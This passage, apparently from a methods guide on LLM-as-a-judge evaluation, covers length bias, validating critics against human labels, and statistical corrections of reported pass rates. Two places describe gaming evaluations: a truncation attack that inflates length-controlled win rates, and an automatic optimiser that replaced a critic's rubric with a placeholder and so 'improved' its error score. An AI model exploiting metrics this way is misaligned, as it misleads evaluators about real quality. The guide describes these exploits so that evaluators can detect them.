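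- Length term: φ × tanh((length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s). Dividing by s, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts them on a common scale. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how much length helps this model.
- Prompt term: (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline and the ψ values describe how the two models respond to difficulty. Including it makes the estimates more precise, because a model may do relatively well on code and badly on advice.

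The researchers estimated the prompt difficulties once, using all the models together. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change existing scores.

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with the length term set to zero. In an invented example, the prompt is average, so its term is zero, the model term is −0.4 and φ is 0.8. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the predicted win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

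To test length control, the researchers asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose, compared with 41.9% and 51.6% after length control. On the leaderboard, length control moved an older GPT-4 version with short answers up 20 places and a Mistral model with answers more than twice as long down 8.

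They also compared their method with the length-balanced win rate and a length-normalised one, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference. "Sensitivity" in the table is the relative spread of a model's win rate across the concise, standard and verbose prompts. The last column gives the points gained by an attack that cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless they were much better than the baseline's and about as long.

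| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Gain from the truncation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The attack works because the regression attributes the losses to the short answers and predicts that the model would do well at full length. A small penalty on large values of φ weakens the attack, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it. An evaluator who publishes an adjusted score should therefore also check for unusually short answers.

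### Does the adjustment remove real merit?

The main objection is that a fuller answer often deserves to win. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier argument that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, setting the length difference to zero removes credit that the model earned. The regression can't separate the effects of padding and content in φ, since both make answers longer and may persuade the critic.

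Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that equal length is a simplifying assumption, but their adjusted ranking matched human votes better than the raw one. The evidence for this is moderate, because it covers 38 models, the improvement has a p-value of 0.07, and the human voters may also reward length. The information argument isn't decisive either, because irrelevant facts also add information.

The regression also leaves a model some of the credit for thoroughness. It estimates φ from differences between prompts, so if a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the regression couldn't separate the length term from the model term. The penalty on φ would then shift the credit to the model term. A consistently thorough model would keep that credit, but so would a model that pads every answer equally.

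Human labels can help settle the matter for a particular critic. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of critics that assess answers about images, defines length bias as

accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

A critic that is right on 90% of pairs where the longer answer is better, and on 70% of pairs where the shorter answer is better, has a length bias of 20 percentage points. This measure does not penalise a critic for choosing longer answers when they are better.

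Reporting the raw and adjusted win rates together lets readers see whether length decides the result. If the winner changes after adjustment, people should check the pairs with the largest length differences to see whether the extra text contains anything the user needed. The result can also depend on the form of the adjustment. Ayyagari tried two forms on AlpacaEval, and only one removed his critics' disagreement about a pair of models. He also points out that length control changes the overall result but not the individual verdicts, so it can't correct the individual comparisons that a team might use as training data.

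### Formatting and style on public leaderboards

Formatting affected Soumik's critics more than order did, and four of the five strongly preferred Markdown. Readability explains little of this preference. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four critics chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened the preference but left it strong, with the bias falling from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

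Unlike length, formatting is usually easy to remove. A program can convert all answers to plain text before the critic sees them. This conversion would be wrong when the layout matters to the task, as when the user asked for a table. In those cases, the evaluator can score presentation as a separate criterion.

Public leaderboards, including those that rely on human votes, have extended the regression approach to style. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression behind its rankings: answer length and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each feature gets its own coefficient, as each model does. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for length, Markdown and loading time. Loading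 time matters for people waiting at a screen, but not for a critic reading stored answers.

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) cautions that such adjustments rest on observational data. Models that write in a positive tone may also give better answers, so controlling for tone could remove some of their real advantage. The objection to length control therefore applies to every feature an evaluator controls for. Experiments that change only the style, like Soumik's Markdown pairs, avoid this problem because both versions have the same content.

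## Checking the critic against human labels

A critic may be wrong about which answers are good even if the evaluator has chosen an unrelated model, hidden the authors' names and balanced the order of the answers. To check this, the evaluator compares the critic's verdicts with trusted human labels on a gold set drawn from the task the critic will judge.

A good result on a public benchmark is a poor substitute for checking the critic against human labels on your own task. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 critics by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. Eleven critics moved at least four places between the benchmarks. Some of this movement reflects small differences in kappa, because all the MT-Bench kappas lay between 0.38 and 0.51.

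### Building the gold set

The evaluator first writes down the decision that a label records. In the refund example, "Does the reply say when the money should arrive, without promising anything the company can't deliver?" has a clearer answer than "Is this a good reply?", which lets every labeller apply a different standard. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for this stage, which includes questions about what the criteria miss and whether anyone should score the quality at all.

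Unclear definitions produce disagreements that look like mistakes by the critic. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a critic and a person each labelled 521 fields from machine-written references. The published counts give a kappa of 0.67, which rises to 0.84 when entry type and DOI, two of the nine kinds of field, are excluded. The rules for those two left room for interpretation. The disagreements over them hardly affected the study's conclusions, because a program had already settled 94.1% of all fields by comparing text.

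The items should come from the cases the critic will judge and include answers from every system under comparison. A purely random sample may contain too few bad answers. If 5% of replies are bad, a random sample of 200 will include about ten bad ones. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that rare failures are expensive to collect, and that nobody knows which answers are bad until someone labels them. The evaluator can add likely failures and borderline cases, such as replies that drew complaints or answers on which two critics disagree. The evaluator must record how each item entered the set, because the results will need weighting.

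At least two people then label every item without seeing the critic's verdict or each other's labels. Labeling short items may take only a few hours. For *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026), two native speakers of Luxembourgish each spent six hours on 500 sentences, or about 43 seconds per sentence. They agreed on 414 (kappa 0.66) and reached a consensus on the other 86. Long reports or computer programs take much longer to label.

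One person's labels are not very stable either. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts assessed 30 answers from an assistant used at AstraZeneca. Each expert saw five of the questions twice, and on average the experts repeated their own labels 82% of the time.

The labellers can settle disagreements by discussion, by majority vote or by asking another person, but they should choose the method in advance. Granqvist and colleagues used a majority vote and took the lowest score in a tie. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, break ties between two people on about 15% of their items. This saves human effort, but it means a model labels the hardest cases in what should be a human reference. Whatever the method, the evaluator should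 keep the original labels, which show how much people disagreed.

Before anyone adjusts the critic's prompt, the evaluator splits the items at random into a tuning part and a test part, with bad answers in both. Answers to the same question should go in the same part, or the tuning part will contain information about the test part. The evaluator can use the tuning part as often as necessary but runs the finished critic on the test part only once. If someone changes the prompt because the result is disappointing, the old test part becomes tuning data and the next test needs new items.

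### What agreement hides

Suppose the test part contains 200 answers. People pass 160 of them, the critic passes 170, and both pass 150.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic passes | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Critic fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

These counts give the following results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (150 + 20) / 200 | 85% |
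| Agreement expected by chance | 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 | 71% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) | 0.48 |
| Sensitivity | 150 / 160 | 94% (95% interval 89% to 97%) |
| Specificity | 20 / 40 | 50% (95% interval 35% to 65%) |

The critic accepts nearly all the good answers but catches only half of the bad ones. Its 85% raw agreement with the human labels doesn't show this because 80% of the answers are good. A critic that accepted every answer would reach 80% agreement, with a kappa of zero.

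Kappa measures the critic's agreement with the human labels on a scale from chance to perfect, and here it is about halfway. It doesn't show whether the critic's errors are accepting bad answers or rejecting good ones, so the evaluator also needs sensitivity and specificity. The specificity interval is wide because it is based on only 40 bad answers. Narrowing it to about 10 percentage points either side would take 96 bad answers, which means labelling 480 random items at this failure rate.

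The low specificity also makes improvements look smaller. A real improvement of 2 points, which appeared as 1.7 in Schultzberg's example, would appear here as about 0.9. Error rates can differ between systems, so the evaluator should make a separate table for each system. These error rates can later help correct the reported score.

Both agreement and kappa depend on the mix of good and bad answers. In the next table, only that mix changes, while the critic's sensitivity stays at 94% and its specificity at 50%.

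| Share of good answers | Critic's agreement | Agreement if it passed everything | Critic's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 80% | 85% | 80% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 92% | 95% | 0.33 |

The critic agrees with people most often in the last row, but a critic that passed every answer would agree with them even more often there. For pointwise verdicts, *Balanced Accuracy* recommends averaging sensitivity and specificity, which gives 72% in all three rows.

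Kappa can be almost meaningless when one label is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two experts agreed on 92.1% of 542 items with a kappa of −0.014, because nearly every label was "correct". The paper also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.841. With two labels, this adjusted value is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it doesn't measure whether the experts would agree on the rare errors.

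Norman and colleagues found 85% agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of 0.48, and chance explains only part of that gap. If chance agreement were one third, as they assume, 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. They also left out comparisons that people called ties when calculating agreement, but counted ties as a third verdict when calculating kappa. Agreement and kappa should therefore be calculated on the same items.

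Publishing the four counts lets readers make these calculations. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write tools for finding bugs in code, publishes them for 600 verdicts, each checked by three people. Agreement is 92.7% and kappa is 0.85. The counts give a sensitivity of 94%, the same as in the example, but a specificity of 91%. They also show that specificity ranged from 81% to 97% across six groups of 100 verdicts, which the overall kappa does not show.

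Unweighted counts can mislead when the evaluator has deliberately added difficult items. Suppose the evaluator in the example draws from a larger pool 100 answers that the critic passed and 100 that it failed. About 88 of the passed answers and 33 of the failed ones would be good. Those counts would give a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 85%, which makes a lenient critic look strict. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the pool, 85% and 15%, restores the original figures. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of software classification, uses this kind of weighting for 250 items that overrepresent disagreements between Claude and GPT.

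### Checking scores instead of verdicts

If the critic gives scores, rank correlation shows whether it puts answers in the same order as people do. Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers and d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Suppose people give five answers 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 points out of 10, and the critic gives them 5, 6, 8, 7 and 9. Only the third and fourth answers change places, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

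The critic still scores answers 1.6 points too high on average. If 6 points is a pass, people pass two of the five answers and the critic passes four. A high rank correlation is therefore enough for ranking answers but not for applying a threshold. The evaluator should also report the average difference, which shows leniency, and the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors regardless of direction.

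Mean absolute error can improve even when a critic has stopped judging. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that replaced a critic's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the critic's replies, and it recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the critic's real scores had been. Rank correlation would have exposed the fault, since identical scores contain no ranking.

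Weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones, so it suits only labels that form a scale, such as "not complete", "partially complete" and "complete". Granqvist and colleagues had one criterion with the labels "below target", "on target" and "above target", where the two ends are opposite failures, so they warn against over-interpreting its weighted kappa.

An evaluator who only needs to rank systems can compare the critic's average score for each system with the average from human labels. In *ATLAS*, the critic's estimates of each method's precision had a correlation of 0.959 with people's estimates and produced the same ranking. Such a correlation can be high even when many individual verdicts are wrong, and it is imprecise when there are only a few systems.

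### How well people agree with each other

A critic's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Ahmad and colleagues' critic had kappas between 0.17 and 0.36 with the human reference, while their two annotators had a kappa of 0.69 with each other. The task was clear enough for people to agree on, so the lower kappas were due to the critic.

Agreement can differ a lot between criteria. Granqvist and colleagues' experts had a kappa of 0.63 on whether an answer was complete, but only 0.12 to 0.27 on its relevance, clarity and adherence to the assistant's scope. On scope, individual experts marked between 1 and 13 of 30 answers "below target", which suggests that they read the rule differently. The pooled kappa for all four criteria was 0.54, which on its own would have hidden the low agreement on the other three.

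A critic can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. Mistakes by either person lower the agreement between two people. Suppose each labeller is right on 90% of pass-or-fail items, and all errors are independent. Two labellers then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items. A critic that is right on 95% of items agrees with each labeller on 86%.

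A critic can look more accurate than a human labeller even when the two are equally accurate. A majority vote of three such labellers, each right 90% of the time, is right 97% of the time, and a critic that is also right 90% of the time would agree with that majority on 88% of items. Two labellers agree with each other on only 82%, so comparing the two agreement rates would make the critic look better.

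The same result can occur when one label is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the experts agreed with the model's labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. If two people each labeled a random 96% of items "correct", they would agree with each other on about 92% of items. A critic that labeled every item "correct" would agree with each of them on 96%. The paper's figures therefore don't show that the model labels as well as an expert.

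To compare a critic fairly with a person, an evaluator should score both against the same reference, which must not include that person's vote. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) does this with pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable. For 348 of the pairs, 19 to 21 people had each chosen the better sentence. The study forms panels from the first one, three or five people and scores both the panels and the critics against the remaining people. Critics given the same instructions as the people had high overall agreement but were worse than a single person at finding faulty pairs. With only three labellers, an evaluator can compare each labeller with the other two, then compare the critic with the same two.

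Human agreement is not a useful standard when it is very low. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a test of whether a model labels at least as well as people, and recommends using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Somewhat below that level, even a model that provides no information can pass.

### Tuning the critic too closely

Tuning a critic's prompt on labelled examples can raise its agreement with human labels. Granqvist and colleagues added some of their experts' judgments to the prompt, and the critic's agreement with the majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. But 30 labelled questions is a small sample for measuring a gain of this size, and any item used in the prompt has to stay out of the test set.

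Wahi had a critic rate code repositories from 1 to 5, and tuned its prompt on a small subset until its ratings matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On all 54 repositories, the same prompt matched the reference scores only 51.9% of the time. The paper gives the size of the subset as 15 repositories in two places and 10 in another. Fifteen seems more likely, because senior engineers scored 15 repositories.

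Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. In the larger test, the labels for the other 39 repositories came from a model calibrated on the engineers' scores, not from the engineers themselves. If the critic matched the labels on 12 of the 15 human-scored repositories in both tests, it matched them on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. That could mean the prompt worked only on the repositories used for tuning, that the model's labels were poor, or both. Matching 12 out of 15 was weak evidence anyway, since its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%.

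The same caution applies to choosing among prompts. Wahi tried six versions of the prompt on the 54 repositories, and they matched the reference scores between 42.6% and 51.9% of the time. The best version, which asked for the reasons before the score, matched on 28 repositories, compared with 25 for the original. Asking for reasons first may well help, but this test is too small to establish it.

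Examples in the prompt can also make a critic more lenient. Ahmad and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones. They put four worked examples in its prompt and varied how many ended in acceptance. Every row of the table below covers the same 200 answers, of which people accepted 56.5%. The last three columns are calculated from the published error counts.

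| Examples accepted : rejected | Answers the critic accepted | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 58.0% | 68.5% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 : 2, first set | 55.5% | 59.0% | 63% | 54% |
| 2 : 2, second set | 55.0% | 65.5% | 68% | 62% |
| 3 : 1 | 86.0% | 63.5% | 94% | 24% |

With three accepted examples, the critic wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. Specificity fell to 24%, but raw agreement stayed within the range of the other rows, so raw agreement alone would not reveal the problem. The skewed examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 points on the full test set and by 15.6 points on a second dataset. Skewing the examples towards rejection caused no similar fall in specificity.

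This evidence is limited because it comes from one small critic and one set of examples skewed towards acceptance, which also contained a different mix of question types. Still, as a precaution, an evaluator can easily use equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples, try several sets, and check specificity for each.

### When the incoming cases change

A critic that passes its test can later become less accurate even if its model and prompt stay the same. Customers may start asking about a new product, or a new version of the support agent may make mistakes that were not in the gold set. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" in *PromptOps* and tested it on German and English shopping conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5. They fed 500 conversation turns to each critic and changed the mix of scores abruptly after turn 214. Several methods retuned the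 critic's prompt using the human scores seen so far.

The table shows how much tuning the prompt reduced the critic's mean absolute error. Negative figures mean that tuning increased the error. All figures are medians for one type of change.

| Critic and tuning method | Before the change | Just after it | After the next retuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewritten rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
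| Gemma 4, rewritten rubric | 59.2% | −11.0% | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions and examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4, selected examples | 39.7% | 39.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |

The two rewritten rubrics had gained the most before the cases changed, but then did worse than the untuned prompt. They may have fitted the earlier cases too closely, although the experiment doesn't prove this. The critic with selected examples had gained less but lost almost nothing when the cases changed. By the end, all 12 tested combinations of critic and method were again better than the untuned prompt.

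Real systems would probably recover more slowly, because the experiment immediately supplied a human score for every turn. It also used one dataset and an artificial change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence from outside such a simulation. It reports that safety critics with high agreement on fixed test sets often fell close to chance when the models and inputs changed, although its sample contained only outputs that another critic had already flagged.

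An evaluator can watch for this by having people label a small random sample of recent items at regular intervals, still without seeing the critic's verdicts. If the critic's agreement with these labels falls, re-scoring a fixed anchor set helps show whether the critic itself has changed. In a further test of the rewritten rubric, Kleinkop and colleagues retuned GPT-5.4-nano whenever its average error over the last 20 items reached 0.4 points. Its error over the whole run was 0.47 points, compared with 0.53 when they retuned on a fixed schedule.

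### When the human labels are wrong or disputed

The procedure treats human labels as the standard, but people make mistakes, share prejudices and disagree about what is good. Even a small error rate affects the results. Suppose 5% of the labels in the 200-item example are wrong, among both good and bad answers. Eight good answers would be labelled "fail" and two bad answers "pass". Of the 46 answers labelled "fail", a perfect critic would reject the 38 bad ones and rightly accept the eight good ones, so its specificity would appear to be 38/46, or 83%.

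Software can corrupt correct labels too. In Wahi's contract-review system, a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels and marked a clause as compliant whenever it didn't find a particular piece of text. One reviewer described a missing tax clause as a violation, but the program stored the label as "compliant". An optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the review system's prompt to match that label.

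It helps to recheck items where the critic and the human label disagree. The people rechecking them should not know which verdict came from the critic, and the evaluator should mix in some items where the two agreed. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the critic's measured accuracy but never lower it, because it misses the items that the critic and the labellers both got wrong.

Labellers can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled posts from marginalised communities very differently from people who were not. A majority vote would record the view of whichever group supplied more labellers. The evaluator has to decide whose judgment the score should represent, choose labellers accordingly and report who they were. It also helps to report the critic's accuracy separately for items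 on which nearly all labellers agreed and items on which they split.

A critic can also agree with the labels for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods blind to the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. An evaluator can check for such shortcuts by changing only the detail that matters. For example, replacing the correct date in a refund reply with a wrong one should change the verdict, but rewording the greeting should not.

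These problems are most serious for questions of taste or values, where no further evidence can settle a dispute, and less serious when someone can check the facts. The company's payment records show whether the refund date is right, so the evaluator should take that label from the records and ask people only about things like whether the reply is clear and polite.

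## Correcting a reported score for the critic's errors

An evaluator can use a gold set to measure how often the critic accepts good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects bad ones (its specificity), then use these two rates to correct the pass rate the critic reports. The correction removes bias but makes the result less precise. Correcting one system's score with the critic's error rates on another system's answers can make a comparison worse than no correction would.

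### Solving for the true pass rate

The answers a critic passes are a mixture of good answers that it rightly accepted and bad answers that it wrongly accepted. If θ is the true share of good answers, the reported pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a critic has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 60% of a system's answers are good. The critic passes 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 62%, of the answers. The formula corrects this to (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 60%.

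Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model critics. In the example, the critic's two kinds of error cancel out when a system's true pass rate is 66.7%. The critic overrates systems below that rate and underrates systems above it.

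### Critics that barely separate good answers from bad

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the share of good answers the critic accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. The critic shrinks real differences between systems by multiplying them by J, so the correction divides by J.

A critic that accepts 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones has a J of 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 turns a sampling error of one point in the reported pass rate into an error of ten points. If J is zero, the critic passes the same share of good answers as bad ones, and no formula can recover the true rate.

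A small gold set can also make the correction fail, because J is an estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a critic to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the gold set contained only three items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% suggests that the error rates don't fit the data. The code published with *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* replaces such values with 0% or 100%, so the evaluator should also check the original value.

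### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the pass rate from n test items, the sensitivity from m₁ good gold items, and the specificity from m₀ bad gold items. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of test items grows. On the earlier 200-item gold set, the critic accepted 150 of 160 good answers and rejected 20 of 40 bad ones, so J is 0.44. Suppose it accepts 85% of 2,000 further answers from the same system. An interval that ignores the critic's errors runs from 83.4% to 86.6%. The corrected rate is 80%, plus or minus 10.5 points. Judging unlimited further answers would reduce that margin only to 9.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the gold set.

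*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds small adjustments to this interval and tests it in simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 gold items. The adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 true rates tried. The uncorrected interval missed it almost every time at all but a few rates. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

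Intervals this wide can affect a ranking. In the same experiment, the researchers randomly split the data 100 times and checked how often the scores put all six models in the same order as the human votes.

| Critic | Share of items with human labels | Correct order, raw scores | Correct order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
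| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores were usually already in the right order, and a correction based on few labels added more noise than the bias it removed. The correction helped when it was based on more labels.

### When error rates differ between systems

Suppose the critic with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 for system A also judges system B, which belongs to the critic's model family. Both systems are right 60% of the time. The critic has the same sensitivity for B, but it accepts more wrong answers from B than from A, so its specificity for B is only 0.70.

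| | System A | System B | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Critic's reported rate | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 65.7% | 5.7 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Using A's error rates for both systems makes B's false lead larger, because the correction divides the four points by A's J of 0.70. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the general rule for a new version of a system corrected with the old version's error rates. The remaining error in the comparison is

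(change in sensitivity × θ + change in false acceptance rate × (1 − θ)) / J

where θ is the new version's true pass rate and J comes from the old version. In the example, this is (0 + 0.10 × 0.40) / 0.70, or 5.7 points.

Li tested whether critics' error rates on one version of a coding agent could be used to correct the next version's score. The test used 20 pairs of successive configurations and 250 software problems where automated tests had already determined which solutions worked. With three critics, the correction raised the error in the comparison between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase may be noise, since the correction also magnifies sampling error in the old rates. But the critics wrongly accepted more failed solutions from more capable agents, so old error rates could easily make an upgrade look better than it is.

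A single accuracy figure for the critic can hide differences in its error rate across the conditions being compared. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, compared how often models made unsupported claims under six kinds of prompt. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, Crayton could not establish that the true rates differed. The reference labels also came from another language model rather than people.

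Those 48 labels were also too few for a useful correction. For one pair of prompts, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. In the example with systems A and B, 100 randomly chosen gold answers from each would also be too few, because the corrected difference would be zero on average, with a margin of about 15 points either side.

The gold set therefore needs enough answers from each system to estimate the critic's error rates on that system separately. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with its interval. The systems should not share error rates if that interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero, because a small gold set can miss a difference that matters.

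### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction is built for pass-or-fail verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also works when the critic gives scores on a continuous scale. It measures the average gap between people and the critic on the gold set, then adds this gap to the critic's average on the test items:

corrected average = critic's test average + (people's gold average − critic's gold average)

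Suppose a critic gives 5,000 answers an average score of 7.4 out of 10. On 150 gold answers, the critic's scores average 7.3 and human scores average 6.5. The critic therefore scores 0.8 points too high on average, and the corrected score is 7.4 − 0.8, or 6.6. If the gap between the human and critic scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 across answers, and the critic's scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, the corrected score has a margin of error of 0.20 points. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, using the 150 human scores alone would give a margin of error of 0.32 points.

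A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the result relies on the critic:

corrected average = people's gold average + λ × (critic's test average − critic's gold average)

With λ = 0, the result is the average of the human labels. With λ = 1, it is ordinary PPI. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. This λ is close to zero when the critic is poor. Fiedler shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts, λ = 1/J gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen result. We can therefore compare the methods on the earlier example, with 200 randomly chosen gold items and 2,000 test items.

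| Method | λ | Corrected pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | 80% | ±4.9 points |
| PPI | 1 | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.29 | 80% | ±10.5 points |

All four give 80% because the critic passed 85% of both sets. But the Rogan-Gladen margin is almost twice as wide as the margin from the human labels alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore this critic than to correct its score that way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

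Fiedler compared the methods on real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The critic, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. One third of the questions served as the gold set. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
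|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

The last two rows use the same number of labels. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet sharing Qwen's error rates produced a false lead for Qwen. In biology, the critic's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and sharing error rates turned Gemma's small lead into a 33-point deficit.

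PPI++ identified the right winner in biology but overestimated the lead. Because the critic was so poor, it relied mainly on the gold labels. The published figures suggest that Gemma happened to lead by more than 10 points on the gold questions, and a better formula can't correct for an unlucky or unrepresentative gold set.

Fiedler's simulations also show that correcting both systems' scores with shared error rates can be worse than leaving the scores alone. When the true difference was 5 points and the critic's J was 0.3 for the first system and 0.6 for the second, the shared correction had more bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

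### When the new answers differ from the gold set

Rogan-Gladen assumes that the critic's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test items as on the gold set, though the share of good answers can differ. PPI assumes that the average gap between human and critic scores is the same on both sets, but this gap usually changes when the share of good answers does.

Suppose the share of good answers in the 80% example falls to 60%, but the critic's error rates stay the same. The critic then passes 76.25% of the answers. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 60%, while PPI gives 71.25% and PPI++ with λ = 0.50 gives 75.6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found the same pattern in simulations where the test set had 50% good answers and the gold set had between 25% and 75%. Of the five methods it compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

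Neither correction is reliable if the new answers are easier or harder to judge than the labeled ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied error rates from a whole benchmark to easier subsets of it. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 were above 100%, and 28 of those had intervals entirely above 100%. More labels from the whole benchmark would only have given more precise estimates of the wrong error rates.

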